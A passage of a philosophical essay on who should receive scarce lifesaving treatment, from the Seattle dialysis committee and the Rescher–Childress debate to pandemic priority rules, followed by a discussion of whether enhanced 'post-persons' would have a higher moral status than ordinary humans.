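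The best-known criticism came from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier in a 1967 law review article. They accused the committee of measuring people by the values of a middle-class suburb, and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau had no children, no steady job and no church, so he would have done badly on most of the committee's criteria. Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that doctors could choose patients more or less as they liked while the treatment was experimental, but thought justice required an open and fair procedure once it was established. They didn't know which procedure was best, but preferred any they considered to comparing patients' social worth case by case.

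Most of this criticism concerns the quality of the judgments. Somebody who favours counting usefulness could accept all of it and ask for a better committee, but that committee would still have to make forecasts, and these can be wrong. The Seattle programme hoped to return its patients to work. Ross cites a later review of American records in which 71 per cent of dialysis patients aged 18 to 64 were unemployed. Seattle's patients were healthier than that group because the doctors had selected them strictly, and several did go back to their jobs. But a committee that had applied Seattle's early expectations to dialysis patients in general would have been wrong about most of them.

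The committee chose ten of the first 17 patients it considered, and the other seven died, according to Governing. Sanford says it stopped choosing in 1971, when state funds, private insurance and donations could pay for everyone doctors had found suitable. Lockwood (1988) dates the end to 1967. Panels in other cities were still turning people away. In October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for people over 65, to patients of any age with permanent kidney failure if they or a close relative had the necessary social security record. The extension took effect in July 1973 and covered more than 90 per cent of the population.

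Ross presents the law as a response to Seattle. Rettig (1991), in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, gives more credit to lobbying by the National Kidney Foundation and to the rise in the number of patients from under 1,000 in the mid-1960s to about 10,000 in 1972. An expert committee had recommended much the same scheme in 1967, but the congressional staff who worked on the law had never heard of its report.

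The law paid for more machines, which made selection unnecessary but didn't settle how to select. By 2007 the programme covered 437,000 patients and cost $23.9 billion. Where money was still short, committees continued to weigh social factors. The Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity's *When Will We Ever Learn* describes a South African committee that assessed 2,442 patients and rejected nearly 53 per cent of them, partly on social criteria. The Western Cape government has since adopted written guidelines that rank patients in three categories by medical and social factors. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* explains that doctors, lawyers, patients and members of the public helped to draft them, and that patients can appeal. This procedure is much closer to what Sanders and Dukeminier wanted, although some of the factors are similar to those the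 Seattle committee used.

### Rescher's points and Childress's lottery

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that a committee could count usefulness fairly if it followed clear rules. His 1969 paper, "The Allocation of Exotic Medical Lifesaving Therapy", proposed five criteria, which Queensborough Community College's *The Allocation of Resources* lists as the chance of successful treatment, life expectancy, family role, potential future contributions and past services. He defended considering future contributions on the grounds that society "invests" a scarce resource in one person instead of another, so it may look for the best return.

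In *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?*, Rescher later restated the scheme for newspaper readers. Hospitals would first narrow the field, for example to patients who were likely to benefit. They would then award points, weighting medical and non-medical factors equally, and hold a lottery among the patients with the highest scores. He said that a mother of four must take priority over a middle-aged bachelor, other things being equal, and that there was a case for choosing a brilliant surgeon over a skilful labourer because the surgeon would save other lives. He included the lottery to acknowledge that any such system is imperfect. He thought that refusing to choose would leave the decision to chance, wealth or connections.

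James Childress, a religious ethicist, replied in 1970 in "Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?". He accepted that doctors should first exclude patients whom the treatment wouldn't help, but thought hospitals should then choose at random, by lottery or by order of arrival. He argued that judging people by their contributions reduces them to their social roles, whereas a random choice recognises that each has an equal right to be saved. Random choice also protects patients' trust in their doctors, since a patient who knows his doctor is assessing his value to society has a reason to hide his failures. And it spares dying patients who aren't chosen from being told that other people are worth more than they are.

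Suppose ten patients are medically suitable and a hospital can treat five. Childress would give each of them a 50 per cent chance. If Rescher's points eliminated three patients, those three would have no chance and the other seven would each have a 71 per cent chance. Rescher's lottery therefore helps the bachelor or the labourer only if he scores well enough to enter it.

Rescher's comparison with an investment is weaker than it looks. The labourer also pays taxes, so he is one of the investors and might reasonably object to a return that depends on letting him die. If paying for the machines gave people a better claim to use them, the richest taxpayers would have the best claim, which Rescher didn't want. He could instead drop the comparison and point to the patients whom the surgeon would save, who are people too but are left out of a fair lottery between the surgeon and the labourer.

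Childress's argument about dignity doesn't answer that point. Choosing the surgeon for her patients' sake doesn't imply that the labourer's life is worth less, just as a rescuer could save Fénelon for his readers' sake without assigning a value to the valet's life. Childress's arguments about trust and humiliation are more useful, because they apply even if the hospital's reasons are good. The theologian Paul Ramsey added an argument from ignorance in *The Patient as a Person* (1970). In the passage that Sefaria reproduces, he says that lives aren't negotiable against one another, and also that we have "no way of knowing" how to estimate a person's social worth. His argument from ignorance is convincing about the chemist and the accountant, but much less so about a person with one particular job that other patients' lives depend on.

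### Kamm's objection and the pharmacist

In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm objected to choosing a patient for the extra good he can produce even when we know he will produce it. She thought this treats people merely as means, because we decide against the other patient "on the grounds that he is not a means". She had in mind Kant's formula of humanity, but her complaint is that we judge the rejected patient by a standard suited to tools and find him inadequate, not that anybody uses him.

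Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, answers her with a case. You have enough medicine for either one adult or two children. A pharmacist and two children are on the brink of death, and three more children are severely ill. If you save the pharmacist, she can make more medicine in time for the three, though not for the two. If you save the two children, everybody else dies. Chappell says you should save the pharmacist, because four people will live instead of two.

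He points out that this doesn't require giving the pharmacist any extra value in herself. Her life counts once, and so does the life of each of the three children. If we ignored the children, he argues, we would give less weight to people we could save merely because the medicine would reach them through somebody else.

Chappell then replaces the pharmacist with a machine, following a suggestion from the philosopher Toby Ord. You can give the medicine to the two children, or put it in a duplicator that will produce enough for the other three. Most people who think that numbers matter would use the duplicator, and nobody would accuse them of judging the two children by their usefulness. Saving the pharmacist has the same effect as using the duplicator, except that it also saves her life. It is hard to see how saving an extra person could make the choice worse.

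This is a good reply to the charge that the two children count only as means. If nobody else were ill, you would save them instead of the pharmacist, and you would make sacrifices of your own to save all three. They lose only because there are more people on the other side, as two people on an island might if a boat could reach either them or four people on another island. Someone who thinks numbers never matter could reject the choice in all these cases, but that objection would apply to much more than usefulness.

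Kamm could still say that it is unfair for the two children to have no chance. Tossing a coin would give both groups an equal chance, but three people would live on average, one fewer than if the larger group were saved. Someone could accept that loss in a single accident involving six strangers, but a health service would find it much harder to justify the same loss every week.

The case also assumes that you know what the pharmacist will do. If she had only a 40 per cent chance of making the medicine in time, saving her would save 2.2 people on average (herself and 40 per cent of three), still slightly more than two. If the chance were one in three, the options would be equal, and below that you should save the two children. You should also save them if another pharmacist were about to arrive with enough medicine for the three, because they would then get it without her.

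### Which benefits should a hospital count?

The three people the pharmacist helps need the same medicine as everyone else and will die without it. Most patients who are useful to others help them in smaller or more varied ways. In "Separate spheres and indirect benefits" (2003), the philosopher Dan Brock asked whether a health service should count only health benefits, and whether it should count only benefits to the patients it treats. People often confuse these two questions. The examples in the table, which are not Brock's, show that they have separate answers.

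| Who benefits | Health benefit | Other benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | She survives | She can go back to a job she enjoys |
| Other people | Three children get the medicine she makes | Her employer loses fewer working days |

A hospital that counted only health benefits could still save the pharmacist, because the children's survival is a health benefit. It would have to ignore the children if it counted only benefits to the patient being treated. So one can accept Chappell's argument and still refuse to count the employer's gains.

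Fairness is a better argument for counting only health than the argument that health is the purpose of a health service. That purpose explains why hospitals don't sell insurance, but not why they should ignore the other effects of what they do. No hospital would burn its waste next to a school on the grounds that education was another department's responsibility. The fairness argument is that sick people have an equal need for treatment, and many of them are unemployed, retired or disabled. If a hospital counted earnings, it would repeatedly put the same people last, usually people who were already worse off.

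The size of the extra benefit also matters. In "Are There Irrelevant Utilities?", Kamm supposes that we can save either A or B, and that saving A would also let us cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide which of them dies. A utilitarian has to count it, and has to agree that enough sore throats would outweigh a life. Saving the pharmacist doesn't require accepting this, because each of the three children stands to lose as much as either of the other two. Someone could therefore save the pharmacist and still deny that a million readers' slight enjoyment of a novelist's next book justifies saving the novelist over a cleaner.

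Chappell himself doesn't want emergency doctors to assess their patients' social value. He thinks their judgments would be unreliable and biased towards privileged people, and that an official policy of ranking patients this way would stigmatise everyone ranked low. He expects those harms to exceed the small gains, so he thinks utilitarians can support the usual rules of medical ethics. This seems right, but it means that the protection for patients who would be ranked low depends on how the harms and gains compare. If somebody found an accurate and discreet way of measuring usefulness, Chappell would have to reconsider, whereas Childress would not.

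### Priority for "good people"

In the 2012 Practical Ethics post that contains the case of the researcher and the factory worker, Crouch proposed using such measurements throughout the health service. Health economists usually compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in good health or its equivalent). Crouch objected that this counts only the benefit to the patient. He suggested assessing the social impact of different kinds of work and spending more on the health of people in the most valuable kinds. By the same reasoning, he would favour the young over the retired and give more educational resources to talented and hardworking children.

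One reader observed that few people would give a murderer a liver ahead of somebody blameless, but that even fewer would allocate livers by people's potential. Crouch replied that the two cases differ both in whether a person's effects are good or bad and in whether they have already happened. He said his argument concerned only the good the researcher had yet to do, and wasn't about rewarding her.

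Past conduct and expected benefit can favour different patients. A retired nurse who cared for people for forty years may have no more work ahead of her, while a newly qualified surgeon has done almost nothing yet. Rescher awarded points for both, under separate headings, and thought a hospital owed treatment to its own long-serving staff. The physician Henry Beecher described an extreme case from the Second World War, when a small shipment of penicillin reached an army hospital in North Africa. The doctors gave it to soldiers with venereal disease instead of those with battle wounds because the first group could return to the front sooner, although nobody thought they deserved it more.

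A rule that rewards past conduct may also influence what people do in future. American transplant rules give some priority to people who once donated a kidney and now need one. Most people see this as a fair return for a sacrifice, but it may also encourage others to donate. That benefit would come from the rule rather than from anything the patient does after the transplant, so even someone who doesn't think past conduct deserves a reward could support the rule.

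Crouch's argument for saving one researcher on the verge of a breakthrough is much better than his argument for ranking professions. A profession's average usefulness is a poor guide to that of any one member, and several readers thought it unfair to decide a person's treatment by the statistics of a group. The average can also overstate the loss when one member dies, because a hospital can usually hire another surgeon. One reader added that a librarian and a butterfly collector, Borges and Nabokov, had enriched his life more than the surgeon who repaired his shoulder. Ranking them by those occupations would have missed the value of their writing.

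Crouch replied to a related worry by saying that any plausible moral view counts it as good to make people better off by their own standards. That principle is enough to show that a cure for a fatal disease is valuable, but not how many novels are worth one cure, and anyone ranking professions would have to make thousands of such comparisons. Economists might be tempted to use wages instead, which would favour the rich within every country and patients in rich countries over those in poor ones.

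### Usefulness in a pandemic

Official rules have mostly rejected Rescher's wider criteria while keeping a small part of his idea. In 2009 a committee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on who should get ventilators in a severe influenza pandemic. Sanford reports that the committee rejected judgments of a person's overall worth to society, partly because of the "public firestorm" over Seattle. It left open the option of giving priority to people essential to the response, such as health workers, because saving them could save many others. But it called this highly controversial and required good evidence that it was necessary and would work.

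In the same year, Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed eight principles for allocating scarce treatments in *The Lancet*. They used "instrumental value" for priority based on future usefulness and "reciprocity" for priority based on past usefulness or sacrifice. They argued that instrumental value can't be a complete principle by itself because it always depends on another goal, such as saving the most lives. They proposed a "complete lives system" (discussed in University at Buffalo's *The Ethics of Rationing*, 2020), which gives most weight to saving lives, patients' prospects and letting people live through each stage of life. It uses lotteries to choose between patients who are roughly equal, and allows instrumental value only in public health emergencies.

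Emanuel, Persad and their colleagues applied similar ideas to COVID-19 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2020. They recommended that tests, protective equipment, intensive care beds, ventilators, drugs and vaccines go first to front-line health workers and people who kept essential infrastructure running, especially those who were at high risk and hard to replace. They said these workers weren't more worthy than others, and warned hospitals not to use the rule as an excuse to favour the rich, famous or politically powerful.

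Under a rule of this kind, officials ask whether a patient has a particular task in the present emergency, whether other people will die if nobody does it, and whether somebody else could do it. These questions are much narrower than the Seattle committee's. A hospital cleaner might qualify, because an intensive care unit can't run safely without cleaning, but a retired surgeon wouldn't, however many lives she had saved. None of the five candidates in Alexander's account would have qualified either, unless the chemist had been making supplies for the dialysis machines. Officials don't need to know whether the cleaner goes to church or has children, and they can write the list of jobs before anybody falls ill.

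The restriction also fits the arguments about the pharmacist. The people who benefit are other patients, their lives are at stake, and the link between the worker and their survival is direct enough to check. Childress came to accept something similar in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, where he and Tom Beauchamp agree that after an earthquake, doctors and nurses with minor injuries may receive treatment first if other survivors need their help. In the 1842 trial of a sailor named Holmes, an American judge had reached much the same conclusion about a lifeboat. He said that the crew should keep enough sailors on board to navigate and choose among the rest by lot.

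Giving health workers priority because they can save others makes more sense for some treatments than for others. A vaccinated nurse can keep working through a wave of infections. A nurse who needs three weeks on a ventilator and then two months to recover won't be back at work before a six-week wave ends, so her treatment can't save anybody else in that wave. Emanuel and his colleagues admitted that it was uncertain whether workers on ventilators would return in time. They also argued that putting these workers first would recognise the risks they had taken for others and might discourage absence from work. Both may be good reasons, but the first rewards past conduct and the second concerns the effect of having the rule, so neither shows that a particular nurse will save anybody.

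The list of essential tasks can also grow, because hospitals need electricity, electricity companies need engineers, and engineers need food and childcare. Unless priority is limited to workers who are hard to replace, most people with jobs would qualify and most people without them would not, which would bring back a crude version of judging patients by social worth.

*What if some patients are more "important" than others?*, a framework for COVID-19 and other emergencies, considers whether a committee could decide such cases one at a time. The Seattle committee took an hour and a half to choose two patients, but decisions about ventilators may have to be made within minutes. According to the framework, digital technology now lets a large committee meet and vote quickly. Speed was not the main objection to the Seattle committee, however. Its seven members had no agreed standard for choosing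 patients, and meeting online would not have given them one.

Outside emergencies, the official rules on usefulness are stricter. The American Medical Association's code excludes social worth as a criterion. Its section on scarce resources, which accompanies the association's *Ethical Considerations in the Allocation of Organs and Other Scarce Medical Resources* (1993), tells doctors to explain the policy to patients who are refused. The US organ network also excludes social worth, saying that it is a matter of opinion or of luck in the natural lottery. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds*, an interview study, disputes both reasons, arguing that a good medical prognosis is often a matter of luck too and that some judgments of social worth might be as objective as medical ones. The point about luck is correct, but the point about objectivity holds only for a few clear cases.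 Doctors can check afterwards whether a transplant patient survived for five years, but there is no similar way to test a judgment that a symphony was worth more than a mother's company.

People can still consider a factor that the rules exclude. Transplant centres still use committees to decide who may join the waiting list, based partly on social support, past abstinence from alcohol and willingness to follow treatment. In 2025 *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees*, the plan for a research review, listed social worth among the hidden or subconscious factors that might affect these decisions. The labour leader in Seattle also had a medical reason for his preferences. He wanted patients with enough willpower to follow the diet, and he looked for it in men with large families and some religion.

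### What people think about whose life to save

In "Valuing different human lives" (2014), the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and Justin Landy reported nine studies, mostly about age, on whether people believe that all lives are equal. In the first three, participants came close to treating everyone as equal when asked who had a right not to be killed, but treated people much less equally when asked whom to save or whose death was more tragic.

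Participants generally put children before elderly adults, but they often put older children before younger ones. This is surprising if people only want to save the most years of life, since a baby has more years ahead than a ten-year-old. In another study, Goodwin and Landy asked participants to think aloud as they decided. Participants mentioned that others had invested more in the older child, that she had closer relationships, and that she understood death better. Three further studies varied these features one at a time, and each affected people's judgments. The last two studies suggested that relationships explained most of the preference.

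Those results don't show that people value lives by usefulness. A child with close friends isn't useful in the way a pharmacist is, but her death would hurt more people. So having close friends, one of the features that influenced participants, belongs partly in *s*. This makes the Seattle committee's interest in dependants seem less peculiar.

A much larger experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues in 2018 supported the preference for the young, though it didn't repeat the earlier studies. Their website, the Moral Machine, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, the young over the old, and people of higher social status over those of lower status. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the website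 had forced people to choose. When they added the option of treating both sides equally, most participants chose it.

This disagreement matters when basing policy on surveys. The same person may choose the executive over the homeless man when she has to pick one, but reject any rule that favours executives when she is given that option. Her first answer shows her leaning, and her second is closer to a view about how institutions should behave. We can't tell from either answer whether her view is correct. Many of Rashdall's readers in 1907 would have shared his ranking of races, but a survey recording their agreement wouldn't have been evidence that the ranking was correct.

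Surveys can still correct philosophers who appeal to what "everybody" thinks. Anyone who defends equal treatment by saying that people naturally regard all lives as equal has to explain why Goodwin and Landy's participants regarded them as equal much more readily when asked about killing than when asked about rescue. Surveys can also help predict how patients would react to a rule, which matters even if the only aim is to save as many lives as possible. If sick people avoided hospitals because they expected to score badly, or lied to their doctors about their jobs and families, a policy of saving the most useful patients could save fewer people than a lottery.

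## Whether beings more capable than humans could permissibly sacrifice us

The patients the Seattle committee compared were all human, and on the threshold view all had equal moral status, whatever their abilities. Nozick had wondered whether that equality would still protect us if there were beings above us. Philosophers began to argue about this in detail after 2009, when Allen Buchanan asked whether biotechnology could produce post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ordinary human persons.

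Post-persons might have stronger protection than we do, so that it would take more to justify killing one of them. They could have this without ordinary people losing any protection. A separate danger is that ordinary people might lose some of the protection they now have, so that it would take less than it does now to justify killing one of us.

### Buchanan's threshold

In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan accepts that enhancement could raise a being's moral status to that of a person, but doubts that it could raise it further. On the Kantian account he discusses, a person is a being who can act on reasons and take part in practices of mutual accountability. He treats this capacity as a threshold, because people already differ considerably in how well they reason and we don't rank their rights accordingly. Buchanan infers that if technology improved these capacities,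 the result would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He warns that being unable to imagine a higher threshold doesn't make the idea incoherent, but he thinks that anyone who believes in one should say what it would be like.

The differences in capacity that we ignore among humans are small compared with those between us and far more capable beings, so our ignoring them is weak evidence that the larger differences wouldn't matter. David DeGrazia argued that accountability comes in degrees. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it not to bite friends of the family, but hardly anyone thinks this makes it a person. If dogs have a lower moral status because they are much less accountable than we are, then we might have a lower status than beings who almost never reasoned badly or gave in to temptation. DeGrazia thought that such beings would have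 about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals. He was inclined to reject both rankings by giving up levels of moral status altogether.

DeGrazia reported in his reply to commentators, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), that Buchanan remained doubtful. Terrill goes further than DeGrazia in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* (2021), arguing that people who rank persons above animals out of respect for persons' capacities are committed to giving radically enhanced people a still higher status.

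### McMahan's numbers

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) considers what a higher status would mean in practice. He first denies that anyone is literally inviolable. If torture were absolutely forbidden, even the mildest torture would be wrong when it was the only way to prevent a catastrophe, yet an act trivially less bad for the victim, which just failed to count as torture, might be permissible. McMahan finds this arbitrary. He thinks most people really believe that anyone may be sacrificed in some circumstances, though for an adult human these must be extreme. If protection against being sacrificed comes in degrees, some beings could have more of it than we do.

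McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. They also live longer and are capable of much greater well-being. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if this is the only way to save about 1,000 others from wrongful killing. He finds it plausible that the number would change if supra-persons were involved.

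| Victim | Beneficiaries | How many must benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Ordinary people | 1,000 |
| Supra-person | Ordinary people | 1,100, or even 2,000 |
| Ordinary person | Supra-persons | 950, or perhaps 900 |

Requiring more beneficiaries to justify killing a supra-person gives supra-persons stronger protection, whereas requiring fewer to justify killing one of us when the beneficiaries are supra-persons weakens ours. Someone could accept the first change and still hold that killing an ordinary person requires 1,000 beneficiaries, whether those beneficiaries are ordinary people or supra-persons. Our right would then be as strong as it is today.

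Sacrificing us could be easier to justify than sacrificing supra-persons even if they had no higher status. Suppose everybody has the same right, and killing is permissible only if it saves 1,000 times as much good as it destroys. If, for illustration, an ordinary person's life contains 9 units of good and a supra-person's contains 10, then killing an ordinary person requires saving 9,000 units, or 900 supra-persons. Killing a supra-person requires saving 10,000 units, or about 1,111 ordinary people. So we could lose protection because supra-persons had more to lose, even if everyone's interests had the same weight. To avoid this, we would have to deny that our rights weaken when the beneficiaries have better lives than ours.

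A better test of higher status would be how many supra-persons someone must save to justify killing another supra-person. The number is still 1,000 if supra-persons merely have better lives, but it is higher if they have a stronger right not to be killed.

Stronger protection for post-persons could also make ordinary people worse off indirectly. Suppose one of 100 workers has to go into a failing reactor and die there to save a town, and they draw lots, so each has a 1 per cent chance of dying. If 50 of them become post-persons, and the town is too small to justify sacrificing a post-person, the other 50 each face a 2 per cent chance, even though their rights are as strong as before.

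McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely having more of our existing capacities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But self-consciousness seems to have emerged from improvements to capacities that animals already had, and further improvements might produce something equally new. He suggests that supra-persons might experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which would be better for moral agency than empathy. He concedes that such speculations prove nothing, but he thinks the idea of a threshold just below us and none above us is "too congenial to be true".

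### Agar's argument that post-persons are possible

Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that if status depends on cognitive capacities, post-persons are both possible and likely.

He first distinguishes strong from weak thresholds. Once a being has passed a strong threshold, further improvement in the relevant capacity never affects its status, whereas past a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but larger ones might. Language schools use weak thresholds when they divide students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but those who improve enough move up. If personhood is a weak threshold, and all the differences among human persons count as moderate, we can all have equal status and there can still be a status above ours.

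That removes the logical obstacle, but Buchanan could still ask what would give a being the higher status. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to know. If the higher status depended on a form of reasoning that we understood, we could do that reasoning ourselves, however slowly and badly, so we would already have the status. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. To understand the proof, someone must be able to work through its key steps, not just report that arithmetic is incomplete.

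But people can understand what an ability is, and why it matters, without having it. Someone who can't read music can understand what sight-reading is and why it is useful to an orchestra. We can also understand McMahan's example of experiencing other people's mental states, though we can't do it ourselves. Even if Agar is right that we couldn't follow a post-person's reasoning, we might still recognise what made it important.

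Agar thinks we can't grasp the criteria, so he proposes that we defer to beings who can. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999…, with infinitely many nines, equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He thinks we should similarly trust the sincere judgements of cognitively superior beings about moral status. In support, he cites the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are those we would accept if we were ideally rational and informed.

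David Wasserman doubts that we should defer to such beings about their own moral status, or that they would be likely to claim a higher one in good faith. He points out that Smith's evidence is the gradual agreement people have reached about slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women. That agreement falls far short of showing that expert reasoning can settle moral questions as it settles mathematical ones. In these examples, opinion also moved towards treating more people as equals, so they give us little reason to expect wiser beings to discover a status above ours. And we can check for ourselves the mathematicians' claim that 0.999… equals 1, because a third is 0.333… and three thirds make 1. If Agar is right, we couldn't check a post-person's claim to outrank us, and she would be judging in her own favour.

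Agar's final argument is inductive. He sees no limit to how good practical reasoning could become, unlike knowledge of English, which could in principle be perfect because the language has a finite number of words and rules. Within the small range of minds we know about, he counts three moral statuses: the zero status of rocks, the status of sentient animals such as sheep, and the status of persons. He therefore thinks the vast range above us probably contains at least one more. He considers this argument stronger than the one for intelligent life probably existing elsewhere in the universe, which extrapolates from a single planet.

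Michael Hauskeller denies that we have sufficient grounds to expect enhancement to raise anyone's moral status. He treats talk of status as shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. The count of three statuses includes rocks, which have no status because we can't hurt them. On his approach, we can't infer a fourth status just by counting the others. We would have to identify something about post-persons that justified treating them better than us, and being much cleverer might not be enough.

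### Supreme opportunities

If there were a moral status above ours, it wouldn't follow that we would lose any protection. Agar argues that we would, even if post-persons weren't cruel. He assumes that they would treat ordinary people as morality permits, but fears that morality would permit them to do much more to us.

McMahan discussed supreme emergencies, rare cases in which we may sacrifice a few people to save a great many others. Agar adds supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a great harm. We don't let medical researchers kill human subjects, however valuable the results might be, but we do let them carry out lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys. If post-persons could treat us as we treat monkeys, they might sacrifice us routinely, because opportunities to benefit are much more common than emergencies.

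Agar considers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice a person to produce a benefit. The first is that persons are capable of practical reason. They would keep that capacity if post-persons arrived, so they would keep the protection. The second is that nobody involved has a higher status than persons do. Post-persons would have a higher status, so they could remove our protection merely by existing.

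Agar favours the rank explanation because it fits what we accept elsewhere. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to find treatments for people, and in both cases we sacrifice beings of lower status for beings of higher status. But the capacity explanation fits these cases equally well, because neither carrots nor monkeys are capable of practical reason. As Nozick saw, we have never had superiors, so we can't use our experience to decide between the two explanations.

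The rank explanation also has trouble with cases that involve only monkeys. Suppose a vet could find a cure for a monkey disease through a lethal experiment on one monkey. Since the monkeys that would benefit have the same status as the one that would die, the rank explanation implies that this monkey should be as well protected as a human subject. Hardly anyone who accepts experiments on monkeys for our benefit would agree. So something about persons themselves must explain at least part of their protection. Agar could say that this protection requires both the capacity for practical reason and the highest rank, but his examples don't show that rank is needed.

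If he is right about rank, though, our losses could be severe. Monkeys are useful to medical researchers because they resemble us, and we might be useful to post-persons for the same reason. They might also find uses we can't foresee for human brains and bodies, just as we have found uses for many things that apes ignore. We couldn't expect much in return. If experiments on monkeys led to an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, we would treat every human patient before considering a monkey.

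Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons. Once they existed, their needs would take precedence over ours, but we have no obligation to create them. An ordinary person they sacrificed could not complain about them, since they would be acting permissibly, but could complain about whoever created them. Agar doesn't claim that any of this is certain, but he compares it to climate change, where even a moderate probability of terrible consequences gives us reason to act.

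### Whether the benefits could justify the risk

Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but rejects the conclusion that creating them would be wrong. He calls the harm that worries Agar a "meta-harm", the harm of becoming easier to harm permissibly. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015), he gives a political example. Adults have the right to set up political institutions too complicated for children to take part in. Beings who could cooperate in far more complex ways might have a similar right to set up institutions that excluded us. We would be more liable to that exclusion even if they chose not to exclude us.

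Douglas thinks benefits to ordinary people might compensate them for this meta-harm. Agar assumes otherwise because monkeys seem worse off for our existence. But humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar stipulates that post-persons would never mistreat us. He should therefore compare us with monkeys in a world where humans treated them only in justified ways. If morality required humans to compensate animals generously, those monkeys might be no worse off than if humans had never existed.

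This is a gap in Agar's argument. Compensation might even make it rational for each of us to accept post-persons in advance, if the risk of sacrifice were small and the benefits large. But it couldn't make up for the loss to someone who died in an experiment before receiving any benefits.

Even if ordinary people were worse off overall, Douglas thinks the good in post-persons' own lives might outweigh that loss. He imagines a God-like observer looking at a world that contains all the sentient animals we know but no persons. If the observer creates persons, the other animals will be worse off, partly because it will be permissible to sacrifice them more often, but many of the persons will have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't obvious that the observer should leave the world as it is.

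Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, makes a related objection. He grants that post-persons are possible, but says that Agar treats what is bad for ordinary people as if it were bad overall. Suppose 100 ordinary people each lose 5 units of good and 20 post-persons each have lives worth 60. The losses come to 500 and the post-persons' lives contain 1,200, so Agar can't show that the total is worse just by pointing to the 500. (These figures are illustrative.)

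Persson is right that Agar's conclusion doesn't follow from the losses alone. But anyone who weighs the 1,200 against the 500 assumes that we have reason to create people because their lives would be good. McMahan describes an intuitive view on which we have a strong reason to choose the better life if one of two individuals will exist, but no significant reason to create someone rather than no one. He doesn't know how to settle whether this view is correct. If it is, the good in the post-persons' lives would count for little if they were additions to the population, but for much more if a couple were choosing between having an ordinary child and having a post-person.

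Enhancing people who already exist partly avoids this difficulty. Douglas points out that they would benefit, since sacrificing them would become harder to justify. If everybody accepted the enhancement, no ordinary people would be left to lose protection. Agar's objection is therefore strongest against a society in which some people became post-persons and others couldn't or didn't want to.

In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) thinks Agar underestimates the danger. He finds it fairly easy to think of capacities that would give post-persons interests we lack, such as telepathy, lives lasting hundreds of centuries, or pleasures we can't imagine. He also describes how we could lose protection even if there were no status above personhood. What we count as practical reasoning depends on how we live, and post-persons might raise the standard until we no longer met it. Beings who lived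 for 100,000 years might doubt that we could sustain a thought long enough to reason at all, much as we deny young children full standing as reasoners.

However, raising the standard wouldn't change what we can do, so on the capacity explanation we would keep our rights. Post-persons could still mistakenly overlook this and kill us as a result.

Sparrow considers how post-persons would actually treat us more important than what they could justify. Humans treat animals far worse than most moral views allow, including primates that have as good a claim to be persons as some human beings do. He even suggests that mistreating lower-status beings may help to mark who belongs to the higher class. Agar assumes that post-persons would behave well, which separates the question of what they would be permitted to do from what they would actually do, but we would need to answer both to decide whether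 to create them.

### Status based on moral capacity

The discussion so far has focused mostly on post-persons' intelligence. Other philosophers suggest that post-persons would have a higher status than us because they would be morally better. This is closer to the scaling view, because a morally better being will usually do more good.

Parker Crutchfield argues in *Engendering Moral Post-persons* that we should create such beings for our own sake. He expects them to resemble the best human beings, whom he identifies using the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of moral exemplars. She thinks exemplars are people we still admire after close observation and reflection, partly for their concern for others. One of her examples is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief who helped a group of Jews hide in the sewers of Lvov from May 1943 until July 1944. They paid him at first, but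 he soon made saving them his mission and risked his life to bring them food and medicine.

Crutchfield holds that exemplars put other people's interests before their own when the two conflict. Moral post-persons would be at least as good, so they would give up the opportunities that worry Agar. They would also help us prevent disasters, such as catastrophic climate change, that we seem too selfish or badly organised to prevent alone.

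One objection is that they might extend this concern only to their equals. Socha risked his life for other humans, and might not have done so for chimpanzees. Crutchfield replies that beings with a higher status care about a wider range of others. Humans care about more species than chimpanzees do, and he expects post-persons to care about even more. But humans also harm more species than chimpanzees do. McMahan points out that people in the United States slaughter billions of animals a year, mostly for slightly more enjoyable meals. If higher status brings both wider concern and a greater willingness to use others, we can't tell from this pattern how post-persons would treat us.

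Selflessness doesn't settle what to do when other people's interests conflict, either. Socha risked his own life to save others. A post-person who killed an ordinary person to save two others might gain nothing herself, and might even be willing to die in his place if that would work. Crutchfield gives us some reason to think she wouldn't kill him for her own benefit, but no reason to think she wouldn't kill him to benefit others.

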